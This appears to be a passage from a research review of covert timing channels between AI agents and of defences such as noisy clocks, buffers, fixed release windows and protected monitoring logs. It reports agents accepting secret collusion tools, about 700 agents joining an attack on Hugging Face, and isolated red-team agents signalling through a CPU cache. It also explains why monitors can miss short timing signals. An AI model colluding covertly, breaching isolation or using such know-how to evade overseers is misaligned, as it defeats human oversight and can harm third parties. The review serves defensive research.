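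The researchers ran Astra in Claude Code and Fable in Codex on a smaller set of tasks to find out how much of this came from the harness. Astra followed the request much more closely than Fable in either harness, so the ability seems to come mostly from the model. But Astra ended 61 percent of its runs on time in Codex and only 27 percent in Claude Code. The Claude Code runs also went through a different provider, which may explain some of the drop.

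Some agents met the requested time by waiting. The researchers read 49 of Astra's on-time runs on agentic tasks, and in 14 of them the agent appeared to finish and then run a sleep command. An agent that can run such a command doesn't need a sense of time to delay its next action, though it can only add time this way. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko caution that neither sleeping nor stopping early is evidence that an agent was evading a monitor.

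These results concern the length of a whole run. Even if an observer could reliably tell 16 different lengths apart, an hour-long run would convey only four bits, or about 0.001 bits per second. A faster channel would depend on gaps of a few seconds, and the study did not measure how precisely agents control those. The researchers expect agents to get better at controlling their timing, partly because larger models are better at controlling their written reasoning.

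### Seeing when another agent acts

An agent can use a clock to time its own actions, but to receive a signal it must also see when another agent acts. Shared services can make this possible. In July 2026 OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test on tens of thousands of agents that it intended to keep isolated from one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by staff of the AI evaluation group METR and a colleague from Redwood Research, describes how the isolation failed. The agents installed software from a shared repository that did not hide one user's activity from another. Some agents noticed others running in parallel before any agents had deliberately communicated.

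Agents have also measured time through outside services. In September 2026, collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* reported about 18,000 posts by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. Some set up "heartbeats" to find out when their runs would end. noze's *Agents coordinating without being told to*, an account of the same investigation, describes one agent that sent regular requests to an outside counter, so that the count showed how long its run had lasted. The agent later corrected its result, partly because two clocks in its environment ran at different speeds.

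That agent was timing its own run and announced what it was doing, so it was not signalling covertly. The case still shows that an agent can set up a way to measure time without being asked. It also shows that even the clocks available to a single agent may disagree, which would make timing harder to read across two environments.

An agent that can see a difference in timing may not use it. Zhu, Zuo and Sun (2026) found in *Blindfold* that a scripted adversary could use latency to tell whether an overseer was auditing it, but a real model showed no significant effect. None of the studies of time perception asked a model to interpret the gaps between another agent's actions.

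### Agents that receive a channel

Two agents can share a signaling convention because an engineer built it into them, because somebody told them to collude, or because they developed it themselves. An engineered convention is the easiest to achieve. *Whispering Agents* (2025) reports a working protocol designed for covert communication between agents, which uses timing as one of its channels. This is evidence of what engineers can build, but it is little evidence of what agents would do unaided.

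*Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (Zeng and Rudzicz, 2026) tested whether agents would accept a ready-made way to collude. Groups of four agents played either Liar's Bar, a bluffing card game, or Cleanup, in which players collect apples but also have to keep a river clean so that more apples grow. The researchers offered one player a secret tool, either a private message channel or a set of strategic hints, and told it that the tool was unfair to the others. If the agent accepted, it chose a partner, and the tool became active only if the partner agreed.

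Models' willingness to collude in this test depended heavily on the wording. Ten of the 12 models accepted both tools at least 98 percent of the time, while Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused every offer. When the researchers described the same tools neutrally, without mentioning unfairness, Claude accepted the message channel every time and the hints 49 percent of the time. Qwen accepted the channel 58 percent of the time and the hints 90 percent. Raising ethical concerns lowered acceptance, to at most 16 percent of offers among the larger models.

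GPT-4.1 accepted the message-channel tool every time, but only 30 percent of its offers produced a working channel, because it usually chose Claude as its partner and Claude refused. A covert timing channel would have the same weakness because it also needs both agents to take part.

The researchers tested how four small open models played. In Liar's Bar, a player can challenge the previous player's claim. Colluding players challenged 97.6 percent of the time without the private channel and 30.7 percent with it, and their average score rose from 10.3 to 31.8 points per game. Of the 1,869 secret messages they exchanged, about 80 percent revealed the sender's cards and 74 percent included a promise not to challenge the partner. The agents did not need to invent a code, because the channel was private and they could write in plain English.

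### Agents that nobody told to collude

*COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compared agents instructed to collude with agents that were not. The agents worked together on tasks such as transferring hospital patients, assigning software work and scheduling meetings. In the control runs, all agents talked on one public channel. In the other runs, two agents also had a secret channel. Some of these pairs received only their normal instructions, while others were also told to maximise their own joint reward.

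The researchers used two measures of collusion. The first compares how much reward the pair and the other agents each lost by not making their best available choice. If the others lost more, the pair had an advantage. For the second, GPT-5.4 read the messages and rated them for collusion from 0 to 5. The table shows how many of the 19 models shifted toward collusion after gaining a secret channel.

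| Instructions to the pair | Advantage rose | Collusion rating rose by at least 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 11 of 19 | 2 of 19 |
| Maximise the pair's reward | 15 of 19 | 15 of 19 |

The result for agents with normal instructions is weak. Any rise, however small, counted as an increased advantage. If the secret channel had no effect and rises and falls were equally likely, 11 or more of 19 models would show a rise about a third of the time. The result for agents instructed to favour the pair is stronger, since 15 or more models would show a rise by chance only about 1 percent of the time.

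Nakamura and colleagues also point out that they could not fully separate the effect of secrecy from that of having an extra channel, because two agents that can talk more may coordinate better. In one example, an agent in a pair with normal instructions used a secret message to say which task it would take and to suggest that they avoid duplicating work. Some agents planned to collude in their messages but then often chose actions that did not carry out the plan.

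The two experiments measured messages, tool acceptance or actions, but not timing. They provide some evidence about whether agents will collude when they have a private channel, but not about whether agents would create one by varying the time between their actions.

In *Despite Instructions*, Dineen, Ren and colleagues (2026) found that some pairs of models came to share a private meaning in ordinary text messages without being given a code, reaching 98.8 percent accuracy compared with 25 percent for guessing. Other pairs did no better than chance. In *Tool Use Enables Undetectable Steganography in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Rippin, Marshall and Africa (2026) conclude that the main obstacle to hiding messages in text is now getting independent agents to choose compatible schemes.

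Copies of the same model may find this easier, because they tend to make the same choices. noze uses this idea to explain how thousands of agents with no shared memory ended up on one obscure German wiki. Game theorists call such a place a focal point, a choice that people converge on without talking because each expects the others to find it obvious. But a timing convention takes more than converging on a single choice, because agents must agree on which delays count as signals and what they mean. No published study has shown agents agreeing on such a convention for their tool calls without help.

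The largest known cases of unprompted coordination used plain text. METR counted roughly 1,200 agents that sent more than 70,000 messages and files through the shared software repository. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents developed conventions such as "HOLD", "VETO" and "STOP" to manage their joint work, and could do so quickly because they could explain them in words. Agents that had already talked could agree on a timing signal in the same way, but an overseer who read their messages might see the agreement.

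### Whether the signal would get through

A coding agent's reply time can easily vary by ten seconds or more from one step to the next, so a deliberate change of a second or two would be hard to notice. A change of several minutes would be much easier to notice, but few such changes fit into a working session. The earlier estimate of 0.065 bits per second for delays of this size assumed an ideal sender and a receiver who sees every event, so real agents would probably do worse.

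A shared server adds noise to the timing of agents' actions, but it also lets one agent affect another's timing. Because model servers process requests in batches, one user's long prompts can measurably slow another user's replies, much as on the shared computers that concerned Lampson. On a busy commercial service, though, an agent would have difficulty telling whose requests had caused a delay.

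Noise also makes a covert signal harder for an overseer to detect. The best published tests for covert timing may need far more gaps between actions than a typical coding session contains, so an overseer relying on timestamps alone could easily miss a short signal.

Most overseers of agents have more than timestamps to work with. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko read agents' transcripts and found that the agents were sleeping, and an overseer could do the same. But the two researchers warn that a gap in an agent's visible output does not prove that it had stopped reasoning. An overseer could also examine a model's internal activity. Chu describes simple classifiers that do this, which had an AUROC of 1.00 on kinds of collusion they had been trained on but did substantially worse on others. Because these classifiers do not depend on how the agents communicate, they might also help detect signals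 sent by timing, but the tests Chu describes do not show whether they would.

Overseers can also miss signals that nobody has hidden. According to noze, agents first managed to write to the German wiki, a public website, on 24 May 2026 and stopped on 22 June. Their posts were in plain English. The first visits noze lists from internet addresses linked to OpenAI came on 26 June, about a month after the posts began.

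### Why an agent would use timing at all

If agents can communicate in text for a month without anyone stopping them, they have little need for a slow and unreliable timing channel. Even when an overseer reads every message, an agent can convey information through its choice of words, files or actions. *AgenticOS* (2026), a design for a secure operating system for agents, lists timing among the leaks that would remain, along with output size, the choice of content and whether the agent makes a call at all.

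Timing becomes more useful when agents have no other way to communicate. *When AI Finds a Way Through the Walls* (Pinheiro, 2026) recounts an October 2026 report by OpenAI that two agents in separate virtual machines, with no network connection or shared writable files, had exchanged information through tiny timing differences in the processor's hardware. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's isolated red-team AI agents built a hidden CPU cache channel* identifies them as red-team agents, meaning they took part in an exercise to find weaknesses.

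This is the strongest public evidence that AI agents can communicate by timing. Pinheiro notes that the physical mechanism was already known, so the new development was agents' use of it. The result is still only limited evidence about the rhythm of tool calls. Events inside a processor take a tiny fraction of a second, so a program can measure them many times over, while an agent usually takes several seconds for each action. The hardware channel also requires the agents to share a physical machine, but agents that use the same website or tool server could be anywhere.

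### Demonstrated channels and observed behaviour

Timing signals are a concern because many agents share clocks, queues and services, and newer models are getting better at controlling their timing. Copies of one model may also interpret a situation in the same way. A low transmission rate would be enough for a short message, such as a signal to begin something the agents had already planned. The hardware result shows that a lack of network access does not necessarily prevent communication.

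There is more reason to doubt than to believe that most of today's agents could signal to each other by timing. Their ordinary delays are large and irregular. They would also need a shared convention, and no study has found agents developing one for the timing of their tool calls. Agents can usually communicate much faster in text, so timing deserves more attention where an overseer blocks or rewrites the text they exchange.

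Agents' behavior outside such exercises fits this assessment. The agents in the Hugging Face attack and on the wiki wrote to each other openly. Parts of this record are uncertain. Volunteers have linked at least 14 websites to likely agent activity, but much of it lacks independent confirmation, and OpenAI had acknowledged only the German wiki when Axios published *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026).

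No public report describes agents signalling through the timing of their tool calls in ordinary use. This is only weak evidence that it does not happen, because investigators have mostly studied what agents wrote and did. METR had to reconstruct the timestamps in its graphs of the Hugging Face incident and warns that they may contain small errors. These errors hardly affect counts of messages per hour, but they could hide a signal in the gaps between messages.

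## Limiting timing channels, and the cost in speed and evidence

The best tests for covert timing need more gaps between actions than most agent sessions contain, so an overseer may have to limit a timing channel without being able to detect it. The overseer can give the receiver a worse clock or change when the sender's actions become visible. Both methods can slow the system down, and the second can also deprive a monitor of evidence.

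### Noisy clocks

A receiver needs a clock to read a timing signal. Fuzzy time, a defence that Digital Equipment Corporation introduced in 1991, is a collection of techniques that make every clock available to a program noisy (Hu, 1992). The company built it into the security kernel of its VAX computers to counter fast hardware channels. In one of these, processors shared a connection to memory, so a program on one processor could send a signal by slowing down a program on another, which measured the slowdown. This channel could carry more than 1,000 bits per second.

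Gray explained the defence in *On Introducing Noise into the Bus-Contention Channel* (1993). The kernel held back every event that a program could use as a clock, such as the completion of a disk read, until the next tick of the kernel's own "fuzzy clock". The ticks came at random intervals averaging 20 milliseconds, so a receiver could take about 50 readings per second instead of 1,000. Each processor had a separate fuzzy clock, so the sender did not know when the receiver would take a reading. The sender could try to put more information into each reading, but doubling the number of distinguishable signals adds only one bit per reading, while halving the number of readings halves the rate.

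Hu reported that the channel carried less than 10 bits per second after the change, based on a test with a sender and receiver that the company's analysts wrote and ran on the real system. Gray points out that such a test shows only what one pair of programs achieved, so the true capacity could be higher. Trostle (1993) analysed a model of a fuzzy time system with the same average tick and predicted a channel of roughly 50 bits per second. Neither Hu nor Gray could calculate the capacity exactly, because even a tenth of a second of the channel has 2¹⁰⁰ possible inputs.

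Fuzzy time used 5 to 6 percent of the processor's capacity in tests with several programs running. Gray thought the effect on response times might be larger, because a request waits for one tick before it leaves and the reply waits for another, but nobody had studied this. Programs also lose access to accurate time, which rules the method out for some real-time systems. Gray proposed an alternative that leaves programs with accurate clocks and switches the shared connection at random between a secure and an insecure mode. System designers can calculate the trade-off between the covert channel's capacity and the system's speed, and can close the channel completely if they accept the slowdown.

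A noisy clock helps only if the defender controls every clock that the receiver can use. A harness could round the timestamps it gives an agent, but an agent with web access may find another clock, as one agent did when it timed its own run with an outside counter. A receiver who operates an outside website already has a clock. The rounding would also need to be far coarser than 20 milliseconds, because agents usually act every few seconds. Agents also need some sense of time, for example to judge whether a share price is out of date.

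### A buffer between sender and receiver

The NRL Pump, named after the US Naval Research Laboratory, protects a secret system that receives messages from a less secret one. The sender needs an acknowledgement to know that each message arrived. But a malicious program on the secret system could leak secrets to the sender by varying the delay before each acknowledgement.

*A Pump for Rapid, Reliable, Secure Communication* (Kang and Moskowitz, 1993) puts a trusted buffer between the two systems. The buffer stores each message, acknowledges it after a random delay, and passes it on when the secret system is ready. It keeps the average delay close to the secret system's average response time over recent messages. A malicious program can therefore affect the acknowledgements only indirectly, unless it lets the buffer fill up, which takes time.

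If the fixed overhead of an acknowledgement is t seconds and the buffer holds n messages, the worst-case capacities are

without the Pump: 1 / t bits per second

with the Pump: 1 / (n × t) bits per second.

With an overhead of 10 milliseconds, for example, a buffer for 100 messages would reduce the limit from 100 bits per second to 1. This reduced limit has not been fully proved. Kang and Moskowitz derived it by examining three ways to exploit the Pump, but they did not fully analyse one of them, and they judged that combining them would gain little.

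The random delay has no fixed maximum, because a malicious program could make its own delays stand out by exceeding any maximum. The Pump should cause almost no slowdown when no malicious program is present, since a sender that is faster than the receiver has to wait anyway. The researchers made this prediction in 1993, when they had not yet built the system.

A similar buffer could work for calls whose results the agent does not need, such as posting a status update. It would help less with a web search, because the agent needs the actual result, not just an acknowledgement from the buffer, before it can continue.

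### Predicted schedules and limited delays

*Predictive black-box mitigation of timing channels* (Askarov, Zhang and Myers, 2010) presents a defence that can be applied without knowing how the protected system works. It predicts a schedule for the system's outputs and holds each output until its scheduled time. Someone who knows the schedule learns nothing from the timing of an output that leaves on time. If an output is not ready, the empty slot reveals some information, and the defence switches to a slower schedule.

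A simple version with 100,000 outputs shows why the leak stays small. One missed slot could fall in any of 100,000 places, so it reveals at most log₂ 100,000, or 16.6 bits. Ten missed slots reveal at most 166 bits. If each miss doubles the interval between slots, ten misses make the schedule 1,024 times slower, so a program that misses slots on purpose can soon send almost no information through its timing.

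Askarov and colleagues showed that this kind of defence can keep the leak within any chosen limit, but it slows the system. A later paper by Zhang, Askarov and Myers, *Predictive Mitigation of Timing Channels for Interactive Systems*, reports a leak of at most 850 bits over 100,000 requests, with about 30 percent more latency. This is less than a hundredth of a bit per request, but 850 bits would still be enough to leak three 256-bit keys.

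Agents would probably slow down by more than 30 percent because their steps vary so much in length. With the reply times Zhu and colleagues recorded, a slot every 22.2 seconds would make the typical step nearly four times as long, and one reply in ten would still miss its slot.

Another approach is to delay events at random, up to a limit. In *An information-theoretic and game-theoretic study of timing channels*, Giles and Hajek (2002) treated this as a game between a sender, who chooses when packets enter the network, and a defender, who can delay packets but cannot add or remove any. They considered limits on the longest delay, the average delay and the number of packets the defender can hold. With a limit on the longest delay, they found a pair of strategies that neither side can improve on alone, and showed that the channel's capacity equals the information rate under these strategies.

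This is a theoretical limit, not a measurement of a running system. But Giles and Hajek also found a practical strategy that performs well for the defender, which is to release packets in batches at regular intervals. Batching hides when each packet arrived within its interval, but an observer can still count the packets in each batch. If batches leave every W seconds and contain at most k packets, the timing and number of packets can carry at most

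log₂ (k + 1) / W bits per second.

With batches of up to three packets every two seconds, a timing channel can carry at most 1 bit per second. Longer intervals lower this limit but make everyone wait longer.

### Three proposals for agents

*AgenticOS* proposes batching an agent's outside requests and releasing them in fixed time windows. The design would also pad outputs to fixed sizes and divide processor time into fixed slices, so that programs on the same machine have less opportunity to signal through changes in speed. It does not specify the window length or estimate how much information could still get through. *AgenticOS* acknowledges that covert channels "cannot be completely eliminated" and aims to make them too slow to be useful and easier to monitor.

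Metere built a monitor that checks an agent's outgoing messages for many kinds of hidden data. The monitor is part of a product from Metere's own company. To test the timing defences, Metere hid random bits in the gaps between messages and measured how much information a receiver could recover. Rounding the send times to a fixed grid left about a fifth of this information recoverable. Releasing messages at a fixed pace reduced the measured information to zero, in a benchmark with 20 trials per channel.

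The monitor can also add a random delay to each message, but Metere reports no separate result for this. Metere expects random delays to reduce the channel's capacity but not eliminate it, citing a 2012 study by Dyer and colleagues. That study found that low-overhead countermeasures against traffic analysis leak information, and that only a truly constant sending rate defeats a determined analyst.

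Metere's result of zero depends on the sender always having another message ready. The monitor keeps messages at least one interval apart but does not shorten longer pauses, which are common when agents wait for results. The uneven agent in the earlier example pauses for 12 seconds after its first burst of four calls and 14.5 seconds after its second. If a gateway releases its calls at least four seconds apart, the gaps become 4, 4, 4, 12, 4, 4, 4 and 14.5 seconds. Their CV falls from 1.62 to 0.64, but both long pauses remain visible, and the run takes 50.5 seconds instead of 28.

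Dummy messages could fill the pauses. The monitor supports them but leaves them off by default because they are intrusive. Dummy tool calls would be worse, since they could change data or burden someone else's server. Metere also leaves paced release off by default, because users would notice the delay, but doesn't say how long the delay is.

Tailor (2026), in *Verifier-Bound Communication for LLM Agents*, offers a way to calculate a limit on hidden signalling between agents. A small checking program decides whether each message may enter the record that the agents share. The message arrives in a structured envelope with its text, any tool call and fields for its schedule. The checker rejects envelopes that break the rules, which can, for example, restrict times to coarse slots. Tailor proves that, over a whole conversation,

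hidden information ≤ information in the permitted choice of message + declared allowances.

The allowances cover any channels the rules do not fully close, and timing has a separate allowance. For example, suppose the choice of message reveals at most 0.02 bits per turn, the timing allowance is 0.05 bits per turn, and no other channel is open. Then 100 turns can reveal at most 7 bits.

This limit holds only if every message goes through the checker, the checker is trustworthy, and each allowance is at least as large as the real leak. Tailor excludes physical side channels. The assumption about allowances is the weakest for timing, because the theorem does not establish how much information the timing carries, and somebody has to measure or estimate that separately. The schedule fields must also match the times at which the receiver sees the messages, or the checker would control only the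 times written in those fields.

Tailor also shows that a free choice among M acceptable messages can convey log₂ M bits. By the same reasoning, four equally acceptable time slots would allow two bits per message.

Tailor built the system and tested it partly with small open models, but reports no separate result for timing. The main slowdown comes from proving that a message followed the rules. With a proof for every turn, the median turn took 27.5 seconds, so 100 turns would take about 46 minutes. When the system proved only about one turn in six, the other turns took a median of 0.327 milliseconds. If each proof took as long as before, 100 turns would take about eight minutes.

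### The cost of fixed windows

Suppose a gateway releases an agent's requests at the end of every 2-second window. If requests arrive evenly across the window, they wait 1 second on average, so an agent that makes 100 calls in sequence takes about 100 seconds longer. If the gateway also holds results until the end of a window, the added time roughly doubles. Calls sent together can wait in the same window, so an agent that often makes calls in parallel loses less time.

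The assumption that calls arrive evenly fails for longer windows. A call released at the end of one window soon returns a result, so the agent's next call arrives early in a later window and waits for most of it. To account for this, the table's figures use an exponential distribution with a mean of 8.2 seconds for the time between a release and the next call, which roughly fits the reply times of coding agents. At that rate, 100 calls would take about 14 minutes without windows.

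| Window | Average wait per call | Extra time for 100 calls | Limit on timing information, at one call per window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 1.0 s | 1.7 minutes | 0.5 bits per second |
| 10 seconds | 6.0 s | 10 minutes | 0.1 bits per second |
| 60 seconds | 52 s | 86 minutes | 0.017 bits per second |

A 10-second window lowers the limit to the rate above which the Orange Book recommends auditing a channel, but it makes the run about 73 percent longer. A 2-second window adds much less time, but it may achieve little against a model that varies the timing of its replies, because the rough estimate for such a channel was only 0.065 bits per second even without a defence.

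Short windows are more useful against scripts, which can time their requests far more precisely than a model can. But the windows can also slow scripts down badly. The bibliographic lookup in the AgentSpy example made 35 connections. If each connection finished quickly and could start only after the one before it, each would be delayed by nearly a full 2-second window, and the lookup would take about 70 seconds.

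### What smoothing hides from a monitor

A monitor placed after the smoothing gets the same times as the receiver, so it loses the same information. Short windows mostly remove small patterns, such as the slight typing delays that Gianvecchio and Wang's entropy test detected, but they preserve large ones. An agent that uploads a file every six seconds will still show six-second gaps after a two-second window.

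This loss matters even if smoothing closes the channel completely. An agent that tries to signal may be hijacked or colluding, and fixed windows would hide the attempt from the overseer, who would want to know about it before the agent tries another channel.

The harness can avoid this conflict by recording the original time of each action before anything delays it. The monitor then uses this log, while everyone else sees only the smoothed times. This does not help a defender who can see only encrypted traffic, although the padding that providers added after Whisper Leak does not change arrival times.

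The log needs protection from the agent, which might otherwise change the evidence. *AgenticOS* proposes linking log entries with cryptographic hashes so that later changes can be detected. It says each entry includes the caller, the permission used and digests of the input and output, but it does not mention a timestamp, so anyone who builds the system would need to add one.

Other agents should not be able to read the log either, because the original times would give them any signal the smoothing had removed. The same risk applies to an AI model that monitors the log, especially if it is a copy of the model it watches, so it should have no unrestricted channel to the agents. A leaked log could also let anyone who has the release times calculate each random delay and undo its effect. Gray raised a similar concern about fuzzy time, which loses much of its effect if an attacker can later work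 out when the random ticks occurred.

### Who should see which times

A sensible rule is to give each party only as much detail about timing as its job requires.

| Who | What they should see | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Other agents, websites and outside tool providers | Release times only | Original times would bypass the smoothing |
| The agent itself | A clock as coarse as its task allows | It has to judge whether information is out of date |
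| The automated monitor | Original times, without permission to change them | Small changes may be the only evidence |
| A human investigator | Original times for the sessions under investigation | Access to every session would expose too much about users |

Exact times can reveal a lot about people even if the log contains no text. A coding agent's log can show when a developer starts work, how long they take to approve each action and when they take a break. Zhang, Deng and colleagues could often narrow down a person's occupation just from which agents they used, so a list of sessions can also be sensitive.

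Deleting exact times early would reduce this risk, but some tests need them. The best published tests for covert timing may need about 2,000 gaps between calls, which take ten days to collect from an agent that makes 200 calls a day. Detecting a slow leak of extra calls can take longer, but it requires only daily totals. A company could keep exact times for a few weeks and daily totals for much longer. If it discovered an incident months later, it could still check the agent's daily totals but could no longer look for a signal in the gaps.
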